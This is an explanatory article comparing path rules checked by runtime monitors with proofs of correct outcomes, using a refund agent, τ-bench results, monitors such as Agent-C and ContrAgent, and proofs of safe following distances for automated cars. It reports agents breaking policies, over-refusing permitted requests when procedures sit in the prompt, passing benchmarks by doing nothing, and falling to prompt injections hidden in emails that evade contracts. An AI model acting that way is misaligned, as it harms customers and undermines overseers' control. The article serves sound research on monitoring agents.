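# Path Safety Rules and Proofs of Correct Outcomes in Autonomous Systems

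## Paths, outcomes and the ways of checking them

An autonomous system is a program or machine that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without a person directing each step. Some are software agents, in which a language model reads requests and issues commands to databases and payment services. Others drive cars or determine whether an airliner should climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Whoever builds or licenses such a system needs grounds for trusting its decisions. An engineer can check the path, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one run, to see whether the steps were permissible and came in the right order. The engineer can also check the outcome, meaning the state of affairs that a decision brings about, to see whether it meets the goal of the task.

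A run can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred about the outcome from a path that breaks no rules, and about whether mathematical proofs of correct outcomes would be worth the effort. Most of the concepts they use come from work on program correctness done between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s.

Suppose that a shop uses a software agent to handle returns. A customer bought five items at $12 each, paid $60 and sent four of them back, so the shop owes the customer $48. The shop has given the agent four rules:

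- authenticate the customer before touching the order;
- have the customer confirm the exact amount before paying it;
- refund each order once at most;
- never refund more than the $60 that the customer paid.

Agents in research settings work under much the same rules. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), language-model agents serve simulated customers of an online shop and an airline. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer, list the details of any change to an order and get an explicit yes, and return or exchange a delivered order only once.

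### Paths and path rules

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave paths a precise mathematical form. They treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, each of which results from a single action in the state before it. If the program stops, they repeat its last state for ever. A property is then a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce lies in the set. One good run therefore settles little about the program, since the next run may fall outside. (Papers on software agents also call a path a trace, a trajectory or an execution path.)

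A path rule is a requirement on the order or content of the steps in a path. The shop's four rules are path rules, and they are also safety properties. Lamport (1977) introduced that term in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, which divides what a programmer has to prove into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The bad thing can be any unwanted event, including a clerical slip, and need not involve injury.

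Alpern and Schneider defined both notions precisely. P is a safety property if, for every path that breaks P, there is a number *i* such that every continuation of the path's first *i* states also breaks P. For example, if the agent pays before the customer has confirmed, the violation occurs at that step and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo it. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P. "The shop eventually refunds $48" is a liveness property. The money may still come however long the agent has delayed, so an observer can never identify a moment when the property failed. "The shop refunds $48 within seven days" is a safety property, because it has definitely failed if the seventh day ends without payment. Many everyday requirements mix the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of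 a safety property and a liveness property.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time along a path. Its basic operators for the future are *always* and *eventually*. Rules for agents lean more on operators for the past, since anyone who must decide whether to let an action through has only the history to go on. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, who built a guard program for tool-using agents, express their rules with three of these. *Previous* means that something held at the preceding relevant event. *Once* means that a matching event occurred earlier. *Since* means that a condition has held continuously from some earlier event until now. With an arrow for "implies", the shop's rules become:

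- always (refund → once authenticated)
- always (refund of $x → once confirmed $x)
- always (refund → not once refund)
- always (refund of $x → x ≤ 60)

Checking the cap on the amount requires only the current state, while checking authentication, confirmation and the limit of one refund requires a record of past events. If authentication could lapse, the shop might use *since* to require that the customer has stayed logged in since giving a password. Sankar and colleagues also let a rule's author restrict an operator to events that concern the same person, conversation or resource. Without such a restriction, a confirmation for one order might count towards a refund on another.

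### Preconditions, postconditions and two kinds of correctness

None of the four formulas contains the number 48 or the number of items that came back, so the shop needs a different form of statement to specify what the agent is supposed to achieve. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation P {Q} R, which programmers now call a Hoare triple. It means that if the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes.

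Hoare's example was a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. To divide 60 by 12, it runs the loop five times and ends with q = 5 and r = 0. Hoare proved that whenever the program finishes, r is smaller than y and x = r + y × q. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that remains true after each pass through the loop. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0, and each pass preserves it, because r falls by y and y × q rises by y. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so r < y at the end.

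If y is 0, subtracting it leaves r unchanged, so the test 0 ≤ r never fails and the program runs for ever. Hoare's triple is still true, because it describes the results only "provided that the program successfully terminates". This guarantee, that the result is right if the program finishes, is called partial correctness. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. Proving it for the division program takes a further precondition, y > 0, and a different kind of argument: r shrinks by at least 1 on every pass and cannot fall below 0, so the loop must end. Alpern and Schneider observed that the two patterns are general: proofs of safety properties rest on invariants, and proofs of liveness properties on a quantity that cannot decrease for ever. Manna and Pnueli (1974), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended Hoare's method so that one proof could establish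 both the right result and termination.

For the refund agent, the precondition is that the customer has returned four of five $12 items and has not yet received a refund. The postcondition is that the total refunded equals $48. A partially correct agent never closes the case with any other total. An agent that keeps asking the customer for details forever, and so never issues a refund, is also partially correct. Total correctness excludes this agent because it also requires that the case eventually be closed.

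Partial correctness is a safety property, and Lamport used it as the standard example of one, because the bad thing it rules out is finishing in a state that violates the postcondition. So the distinction between path rules and outcomes is different from the one between safety and liveness. "Never close the case with a total other than $48" is a safety property about an outcome, and "answer every question the customer asks, sooner or later" is a liveness property about the path. An outcome claim is one that refers to the goal of the task, here the sum that the shop owes. A specification, the formal statement of what a system must do, can contain path rules, postconditions or both.

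Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, makes a related distinction between functional and behavioural correctness. Functional correctness is a relation between inputs and outputs, which the engineer evaluates when the program terminates. Behavioural correctness concerns what a system does over time, relative to its goals and constraints. Foster thinks agents need the wider notion because they may run indefinitely, because their goals are often only partly specified, and because an agent that misses its goal may still have acted reasonably on the information it had. Foster grants that temporal logic has for decades dealt with programs that never stop, but claims that agents make this specialist concern an ordinary one. Behavioural correctness, as Foster uses the term, includes temporal properties, safety envelopes (sets of states that the agent must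 never leave, such as a refund total between $0 and $60) and measures of how good the results are. A system can therefore be behaviourally deficient without breaking any path rule.

### Four runs of the refund agent

The table sets out four ways in which the agent might handle the order. In each of them it begins by authenticating the customer.

| What the agent does next | Keeps the path rules? | Reaches the correct outcome? |
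|---|---|---|
| Has the customer confirm $48, refunds $48 | Yes | Yes |
| Miscounts the returns as three, has the customer confirm $36, refunds $36 | Yes | No: $12 short |
| Refunds $48 without asking | No | Yes |
| Closes the case without a refund | Yes | No: $48 short |

The $36 refund satisfies every formula in the list. The customer confirmed an exact amount, and the agent paid that amount once and stayed under $60. The customer might have caught the mistake by doing the sum before confirming, but the confirmation rule requires only a yes, and people say yes to plausible figures. The agent then cannot send the missing $12 without breaking the limit of one refund per order.

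The run without a refund complies because each rule begins "if the agent refunds", and an agent that never refunds cannot break such a rule. Sometimes inaction is also the correct outcome. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*, as containing some tasks in which the agent must refuse the customer and others in which it must carry out a change correctly. In the shop's case, closing the case without payment would have been correct if the customer had kept all five items. The shop's four rules allow the agent to do so whether or not a refund is due.

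If an agent issues a correct $48 refund without the customer's confirmation, every balance still ends up as it should. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results corrupt successes, tasks that an agent completes through rule violations. How much they matter depends on the rule broken. Authentication protects other customers from strangers who might tamper with their orders, and its value does not show in an honest customer's final balance. Confirmation gives the customer a chance to choose an exchange instead. Other rules are mostly procedural. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that agents in *τ²-bench* logs wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message. The benchmark's instructions forbid this, but it need not change the database.

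*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines "reliable capability" as completing a task through actions that are all admissible, which requires a yes in both columns of the table. Capability means that at least one possible run reaches the goal, while reliability means that every action in the run the agent actually takes is admissible. Of the four runs, only the confirmed refund of $48 meets this definition.

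### What an engineer claims and how the engineer backs it up

An engineer chooses what to claim about the system, a path rule or an outcome, and independently chooses how to support the claim. These choices are easy to confuse because software guards usually enforce path rules and textbooks illustrate program proofs with postconditions, so "monitoring" can come to stand for the path and "proof" for the outcome.

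The methods differ in when they work and how many runs they cover. Tests and audits examine completed runs. A monitor inspects each proposed action at run time and allows, blocks or replaces it, so it covers every run that passes through it, one action at a time. Model checking automatically explores all the states of a finite model to find any that violate a property. Theorem provers such as Lean, Isabelle and KeYmaera X check every step of a mathematical proof that people, or increasingly AI systems, write in them. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, such as orders of any size at any price.

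Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 path rules for retail, airline and telecom agents in the theorem prover Lean, 583 lines in all. Before each tool call, their monitor checks the call against these rules and a trusted record of the database and earlier events. It admits the call only if some permission covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no evidence is missing or malformed. They also proved in Lean that the monitor's decision matches the temporal-logic meaning of the rules for every possible history. Lean checks this proof once, when someone builds the policy, and the monitor constructs no new proofs while the agent works. The guarantee assumes that the monitor's record is faithful and that every consequential call passes through the monitor.

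This is a strong result about rules. If the shop installed its four rules in such a monitor, the monitor would allow the $36 refund, with a machine-checked proof that the decision was correct under those rules.

Path rules can be checked without a theorem prover. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) audits them afterwards on recorded logs, and its test material includes 300 runs sampled from the 1,980 that *τ-bench* released. Claims about outcomes can also be checked without a proof. At the end of each *τ-bench* conversation, a script compares the shop's database with the goal state written by the test's designers. This simple outcome check covers only that run.

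Each method can serve either claim, as the refund example shows:

| Method | Path rule: "the customer confirmed the exact amount before the refund" | Outcome: "the case closes with $48 refunded" |
|---|---|---|
| Test or audit | Search the log for a matching confirmation (*Write Once, Check Many*) | Compare the final database with the expected one (Yao and colleagues) |
| Monitor | Block a refund that lacks a matching confirmation (Sankar and colleagues) | Multiply $12 by the number of returned items and block any other amount |
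| Model checking | Explore a finite model of agent and shop for an unconfirmed refund | Explore the same model for a closed case with the wrong total |
| Theorem prover | Prove that the monitor admits only calls that satisfy the rule (Sankar and colleagues) | Prove, for all orders, that the refund equals price times items returned |

The cells in the right-hand column require more work from the engineer. Somebody has to write down what the correct amount is, in general or for this order, and connect it to facts about the world. A proof about outcomes also needs a world model, the mathematical description of the environment that the proof assumes. For the shop, this model would include the assumption that the returns database lists exactly the items that came back in the post.

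A monitor for outcomes is also limited, because it can block a wrong payment, such as $36, but cannot make the agent send the right one. If the agent pays nothing, the monitor has nothing to block. To catch that failure, it would also have to check the step that closes the case.

As a middle way between watching and proving, the agent can attach a certificate to a single decision. A certificate is evidence that a small, trusted checker can verify. For the refund, this might be the four return records, the price of each item and the sum. The checker looks up the four records and adds the four prices, which doesn't require a theory of how the agent reasons.

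### Four meanings of a correct decision

Writers on autonomous systems use "correct" in at least four senses, and a proof or test that shows a system is correct in one sense may not show that it is correct in the others. The right-hand column of the table of runs uses the word without distinguishing these senses.

In the most direct sense, a decision is correct if it reaches the goal. Hoare held that the most important property of a program is whether it does what its user intends, and a postcondition is an attempt to write that intention down. The $48 refund is correct in this sense, with or without confirmation.

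A stricter test is whether the decision was the best available. The shop might be able to send the $48 to the customer's credit card, where it arrives after a week, or to a gift card at once. Both satisfy the postcondition, but the choice matters to a customer who needs the money today or who will never shop there again. Conversely, if the payment service is down, the best available decision may be to record the claim and pass it to a human colleague, even though no refund follows that day. Foster describes a standard measure for this sense, called regret and defined as V\* − V^π, where V\* is the value that an optimal policy with full information would achieve and V^π is the value that the agent's own policy achieves. (A policy here is a complete scheme for choosing actions, not the shop's rulebook.) If each dollar by which the refund misses $48 counts as a loss of one, the regret is 0 for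 both $48 runs, 12 for the $36 run and 48 for the run without a refund. Since the best policy is often unknown, Foster also mentions a more modest test, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, where the outcome only has to clear a threshold for being good enough.

In benchmarks, "correct" usually means that the result matches a reference answer, and task success is the share of test tasks that end in a correct result. Yao and colleagues give a run a score of 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated one and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. To justify using a single reference answer, they rewrote each customer's instructions until only one final state seemed possible. They also ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each retail task and inspected the tasks with low success rates. They acknowledged that a run that scores 1 may still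 not be successful, because the agent might have issued a return without the customer's confirmation. Later benchmarks have kept this design. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which language models build agents, scores an airline agent on 50 cases by the same formula. A second model judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its judgement does not count toward the score.

A match with the reference answer is evidence that the agent reached the goal, but the strength of that evidence depends on the task and the reference. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks of *τ-bench* and 6% on the retail tasks. In one such task, the customer wants a refund on a nonrefundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and decline, but an agent that never looks leaves the database in the same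 state, so it passes too. References can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which a model must apply a written policy, found a benchmark with conflicting answers for identical inputs, so no consistent decision procedure can match them all.

In the remaining sense, a decision is justified if it was reasonable given what the agent knew, and could have found out, when it acted. Foster connects this sense with Simon's view that real decision-makers have limited knowledge, time and computing power, and argues that an agent's decision may have to be judged relative to those limits. Courts and accident investigators judge people in a similar way.

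An agent can act with good justification and still fail, or succeed without it. Suppose that a warehouse worker scans one parcel twice, so the returns database shows four items when only three came back. The agent reads the database, computes 4 × $12, has the customer confirm $48 and pays. It has followed every rule and drawn the right conclusion from the best evidence available to it, but the shop has lost $12. Now suppose that the database is accurate but the agent never opens it. The agent correctly guesses that four items came back, the customer confirms, and the agent pays $48. The final database matches the reference answer, but guessing may cost somebody money on the next order.

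## The case for constraining the path

An additional path rule requiring agents to open the returns database before paying a refund would have exposed the agent that guessed the $48. Engineers who want to base assurance on the path care about cases like this, where how an agent reached a result matters even when the result is fine. They worry more about runs in which each step is permissible but the steps together cause harm.

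*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) starts from combinations of actions that are each permitted but may together break a rule. A company may allow an agent to query a restricted database and also to send emails. If the agent queries the database and then emails somebody outside the company, it may have leaked the data, yet an inspector who saw only one of these actions would find nothing wrong. In another example, a bank keeps an information barrier between its advisers and its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both agents stay within their own permissions, but the trading agent's reply may contain information that the adviser must not hold alongside the deal data.

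*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) adds two examples of harm that builds up gradually and doesn't require an attacker. An agent that manages a 5G network can lower the priority of public-safety traffic a little at a time, passing the local check at each step, until the network misses its mandated recovery window. A hospital agent can bring forward several discharges, each with good reason, and together they can break a rule about how long in total the hospital must observe its patients.

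Engineers can also use path rules without understanding the model that makes the decisions. A rule refers to the agent's tool calls, their arguments and its earlier actions, all of which an outside program can record. The engineer can replace the language model and keep the rules. Kaptein and colleagues think this matters because a language model may take different steps each time it receives the same task, which leaves "no single behavior to verify" before deployment.

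A monitor can stop a bad step before it takes effect. This matters a lot when the step is a payment or an email to a stranger, which the company cannot take back after an audit finds the mistake. People can also read the rules. Sankar and colleagues' whole set is a few hundred lines long. Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules in practice to be simple tests, such as whether an approval has been given, which a compliance officer could set up from templates without programming.

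### A policy as a function of the path

Kaptein and colleagues express a rule as a function that an engine evaluates each time the agent proposes an action:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A identifies the agent and includes what the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and risk class. P is the path so far, a list of completed steps with the type, input and output of each. The proposed action s\* has a type and an input but no output yet, because the engine evaluates it before the agent carries it out. Σ is a shared record that the engine keeps for all the organisation's agents. It holds facts that no single path contains, such as which agents have read data from one side of the bank's barrier. The resulting number is the probability that the action would violate the policy.

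For the shop's confirmation rule, the function searches P for a confirmation of the amount in s\* and returns 0 if it finds one and 1 if it does not. Other policies give graded answers, such as one of the paper's examples, which covers actions that send data outside the company. It divides the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the highest level on the scale, so an agent that has read level-3 data on a five-level scale gets 0.6 when it tries to send an email. The same inputs must always produce the same answer so that an auditor can reproduce the engine's decisions.

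Several policies usually apply at once, and the engine combines their scores π₁, π₂ and so on into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

If any policy returns 1, then v is 1. Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Kaptein and colleagues interpret v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, which is correct only if violations of different policies are statistically independent. Low scores also add up, so ten policies that each return 0.1 give v = 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of rules could therefore block actions that no single rule would block.

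Depending on v, the engine lets the action through, pauses it (for example, to ask a person for approval or give the agent a hint), or blocks it and ends the task. The organisation sets the thresholds. In the paper's formulation, the organisation should get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of tasks that end in a violation below a budget B. The budget alone would be a poor objective, because an engine could meet it by blocking every task.

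Access control, the familiar system of permissions, is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not, and it ignores P, Σ and the action's input. The shop's agent needs permission to issue refunds, and once it has that permission, access control cannot stop it from paying before the customer confirms. Prompting, which means writing the rule into the model's instructions, does not fit the function. An instruction makes bad proposals rarer, but nothing evaluates the proposals that the model makes anyway. (The paper's abstract lists prompting among the special cases, while the main text calls it "not a case at all".)

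The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are at Kyvvu, and they present the company's product, an engine of this kind, as the reference implementation. The engine's scores express how serious a concern is. The scores are not yet real probabilities, because nobody has enough labelled runs to calibrate them. Kaptein and Khan call calibration the central open problem. They also assume that agents do not plan their way around the rules, and they describe this assumption as fragile.

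### Agent-C: checking rules while the model writes

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has a guarantee that covers whole sessions.

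A rule in Agent-C can require something of every call to a tool, require that some call occur, or relate two calls in time. Slightly simplified, the authentication rule for the retail tasks of *τ-bench* reads:

before( get_order_details(order), True, f: find_user_id_by_email(email), output(f) = owner(order) )

The first entry is the call that the rule restricts, and the second specifies when the restriction applies, which here is always. The third is the call that the agent must have made earlier, and the fourth is a condition that links the two calls. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic: for every time t at which the agent calls get_order_details, there is an earlier time t′ at which it called find_user_id_by_email and received the ID of the order's owner.

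The owner's ID comes from the shop's database, through a read-only function that the tool's developers supply. Such functions let a rule use facts that are not in the path. Another rule looks up how the customer paid and allows a refund only to that payment method or to a gift card. The prompt also contained this policy, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C tried to refund a credit card payment to a PayPal account.

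The check takes place as the model generates a call:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C reads the relevant facts from the database and appends the proposed call to its record of earlier calls.
3. It passes the record and the rules to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together.
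4. If they can, the agent makes the call. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another.
5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can rewind the text to the tool's name and let the model continue from there. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to prompt again from the start.

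In effect, the solver checks whether the path can still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If it cannot, the path has violated safety as Alpern and Schneider define it. A rule such as "close every file that you open" needs a further check, because the agent could still close the file later. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C runs the solver again, assuming that no more calls will follow, and marks the session as an error if the agent has left a required action undone.

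Kamath and colleagues prove that if the path complied with the rules before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. By induction, every session that ends without an error mark complied from start to finish. They wrote the proof by hand, whereas Sankar and colleagues checked theirs with Lean. Kamath and colleagues' proof assumes that the database is consistent and that no other process changes it. A shop with several agents and clerks would have to ensure this.

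The proof also takes the rules as given. The refund rule printed in the paper tests only whether the name of the payment method contains "gift_card", but the written policy requires a gift card that already exists in the customer's account. The theorem does not guarantee that a session ends or achieves anything for the customer.

The evaluation of Agent-C used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Conformance is the share of runs that followed the policy. Utility is the share of runs that both followed the policy and reached the result the benchmark defines as correct.

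| Model and tasks | Conformance without → with Agent-C | Utility without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

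The theorem predicts full conformance, so the middle column mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The rise in utility is more informative, because a guard that blocks calls might be expected to reduce utility. Some of the rise may come from the measure itself, which doesn't count correct results that an unguarded agent reached by breaking a rule.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 hostile retail tasks, in which the simulated customer seeks something the policy forbids. Sonnet carried out the harmful plan in five without Agent-C and in none with it. However, Agent-C slowed ordinary tasks, raising the average time with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

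### Simpler rules and contracts

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a plainer language, in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. When the agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the check), the system prompts the user to inspect the transfer (the enforcement). Other enforcements stop the agent, substitute a fixed action or have the language model re-examine its plan. A check on an action uses only the current state and the proposed action, so the shop could enforce "confirm before paying" only if the state recorded the confirmation.

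In tests on household tasks for a robot, AgentSpec rules prevented every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, across ten categories. The agent completed 54.3% of safe tasks with the rules, down from 58.6% without them. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result shows how well such rules stop foreseen dangers.

Kamath and colleagues included AgentSpec in their comparison, using rules they wrote for it. On the retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 84.1% conformance and 37.4% utility, both well below Agent-C. On the airline tasks, its utility was slightly higher than Agent-C's (38.7% against 35.8%), but the agent broke the policy in a fifth of the runs.

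*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides each rule into an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For refunds, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee might be that the agent stays within the authorised limit. When something goes wrong, a monitor can report whether the agent or its environment failed.

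The ContrAgent system also tracks duties the agent has yet to perform. Suppose the agent must eventually send a message after each refund. This is a liveness property, so the monitor leaves it pending. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent to send the message and records a failure if the agent still does not send it.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on *SOPBench*, a set of customer-service tasks in which a written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in four ways:

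| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With the procedure in its prompt, the model refused many legitimate requests, and it refused more as the procedure grew longer. Xiao and Liu then switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Prompting now blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while the same contracts still blocked 98%. Under the contracts, the agent completed 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90%. The 98% figure supports the claim that path rules work without any insight into the model, at least for compliance. Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's open-source software. They built the contracts from the benchmark's published procedures, so a company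 with a vaguer rulebook might do less well.

### Checking the workflow in advance

A monitor reveals a flaw in a workflow only when a run reaches it. If developers lay out the agent's steps as an explicit graph, a model checker can search the graph before deployment. Suppose the shop's graph has a node for each of five steps (authenticate, look up, confirm, refund, close) and arrows for the permitted moves between them. The checker doesn't need to predict what the language model will do, because it explores every route the arrows allow. If an arrow mistakenly leads from "look up" straight to "refund", the checker reports that route as a counterexample.

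*Agentproof* automatically extracts such graphs from four agent frameworks, including LangGraph and AutoGen, and applies structural and temporal checks to them. Fang's *AgentVerify* also uses model checking to test agents against temporal-logic formulas. *AgentGuard* (2025) learns a Markov decision process (a model of states, actions and the probability of each resulting state) from the agent's observed inputs and outputs, and keeps recalculating quantities such as the probability that the agent will fail.

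Kaptein and colleagues doubt that an engineer can know the graph of a realistic agent, because the graph may be infinite and may change while the agent runs. An agent that writes and executes its own code can take steps that no developer put in the graph. For such agents, the model checker can still examine the fixed parts of the workflow, but a monitor has to cover the rest.

### What the authors claim about correct results

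None of these papers claims that an agent that follows the rules will reach the right result. In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, each run ends in success or failure and has a utility that the framework's user must define. The policy functions estimate only violations.

Kamath and colleagues go further, based on their tests rather than their theorem, and report that enforcing the rules improved utility in almost all comparisons. Conformance under Agent-C was 100%, so every failed task was a run that broke no rule. With Agent-C, Sonnet still failed about a fifth of the retail tasks and more than half of the airline tasks.

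Xiao and colleagues state that ContrAgent can enforce only what is visible in the structure of tool calls. They replayed recorded attacks on 22 language models. In each attack, the attacker hid instructions in material that the agent read, such as emails. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks lowered the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 18% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values, so the contracts had nothing to flag.

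A defender of path rules could answer that the shop should write a better rule. Agent-C's rules can read the shop's records, so a rule could require every refund to equal the amount due. The theorem would then guarantee only that the agent's payments match whatever amount the shop's own function calculates.

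## The case for proving the outcome

To rule out a wrong refund, the shop would have to prove that its function calculates what the customer is owed and that the agent eventually pays it. Engineers who favour such proofs accept path rules, but they want a theorem that connects the rules to a result people care about. Automated driving is a good candidate for such a theorem because the laws of motion determine where a braking car will stop.

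Carmakers usually support their safety claims with accident statistics and simulated tests. Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, asks how extensive a set of test scenarios needs to be. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those no tester thought of. It also states its assumptions openly. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, value this because it lets outsiders scrutinise them.

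### A following distance with a theorem attached

In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, introduced responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes an RSS rule as a condition and a proper response. The condition is a formula that the car can check from current positions and speeds. The proper response is what the car must do when the condition is about to fail. Each rule comes with a theorem that a car will not collide if it starts the proper response while the condition still holds.

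For one car following another in a single lane, the condition is that the gap between them exceeds

d = max(0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B))

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. The proper response is for the rear car to brake at rate b, which is meant to be comfortable for passengers, after a delay of at most ρ seconds. During that delay, it may accelerate at up to a. B is the front car's maximum braking rate in an emergency.

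Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The formula adds up the worst case:

- While its controller is still reacting, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and speeds up to 22 m/s.
- It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop.
- The front car, braking as hard as it can, stops within 20²/16 = 25 m.

The required gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. Hasuo quotes a published set of values that is identical except for a reaction time of 0.3 s, which reduces the gap to 34.1 m.

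Hasuo proves the theorem by hand. If the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car reacts as late as allowed, the gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink it never grows again. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments.

No rule for one car can prevent every crash, because a car surrounded by others cannot escape if they steer into it. RSS therefore assumes that other drivers observe some basic duties, such as not cutting in recklessly. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, describe this as splitting safety into a lemma and an assumption. The lemma is that no cars collide if everybody complies with the rules, and mathematicians can prove it without knowing how any car works inside. The assumption is that everybody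 complies, which is a matter for engineers, lawmakers and the police.

Keeping the gap and braking when the gap is about to become too small are path rules, and a monitor could enforce them just as it could enforce the shop's. Unlike the shop's rules, they come with a proof of what follows from obeying them. No theorem shows that the authentication and confirmation required by the shop's four rules lead to $48.

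### The proof in KeYmaera X

A reader of a proof on paper has to trust that its author missed no case. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, wrote the two-car rule as a program and had the theorem prover KeYmaera X check the proof. Their program repeats a loop any number of times, and each pass goes as follows:

1. If the gap is at least d, each car picks any acceleration between its hardest braking and its maximum acceleration.
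2. If the gap is at most d, the rear car brakes at rate b or harder. The front car may do anything short of braking harder than B. A car that has stopped may stay where it is.
3. Both cars move according to the equations of motion for up to ρ seconds, without reversing.

When the gap equals d, the program may take either branch. The theorem is that the rear car never passes the front car, whatever the cars choose and however often the loop repeats.

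As in Hoare's division program, the proof rests on an invariant. Writing x₁ and x₂ for the positions of the rear and front cars, it is

x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + v₁²/(2b) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

The second part compares two stopping points. If the rear car braked gently from now on and the front car braked as hard as possible, the rear car would stop behind the front car or just touching it. (The model treats cars as points without length.)

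The invariant holds at the start because the cars are at least d apart, which is more than it requires. Suppose that in a later pass they drive freely, with the rear car at 0 m and the front car at 56.5 m, and their stopping points at 50 m and 81.5 m. In the worst possible second, the rear car accelerates to 22 m/s and reaches 21 m, which moves its stopping point to 21 + 60.5 = 81.5 m. The front car brakes to 12 m/s and reaches 72.5 m, so its stopping point is 72.5 + 9 = 81.5 m. The invariant still holds because the stopping points are equal, and milder acceleration or braking would leave a margin.

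The gap is now 51.5 m, but the formula requires 86 m at the new speeds, so the rear car has to brake. As long as it brakes at rate b or harder, its stopping point cannot move forward. The front car never brakes harder than B, so its stopping point cannot move back. The invariant therefore also holds after this kind of pass, and by induction it holds after any number of passes.

KeYmaera X can in principle handle the arithmetic automatically, but for the free-driving case this would have taken too long. Strauss and Mitsch therefore supplied intermediate lemmas, one of which is the distance formula with the time elapsed so far in place of ρ. They also proved a rule for two cars approaching each other on a narrow road, where both must brake. With the same figures, that rule requires a gap of 163 m.

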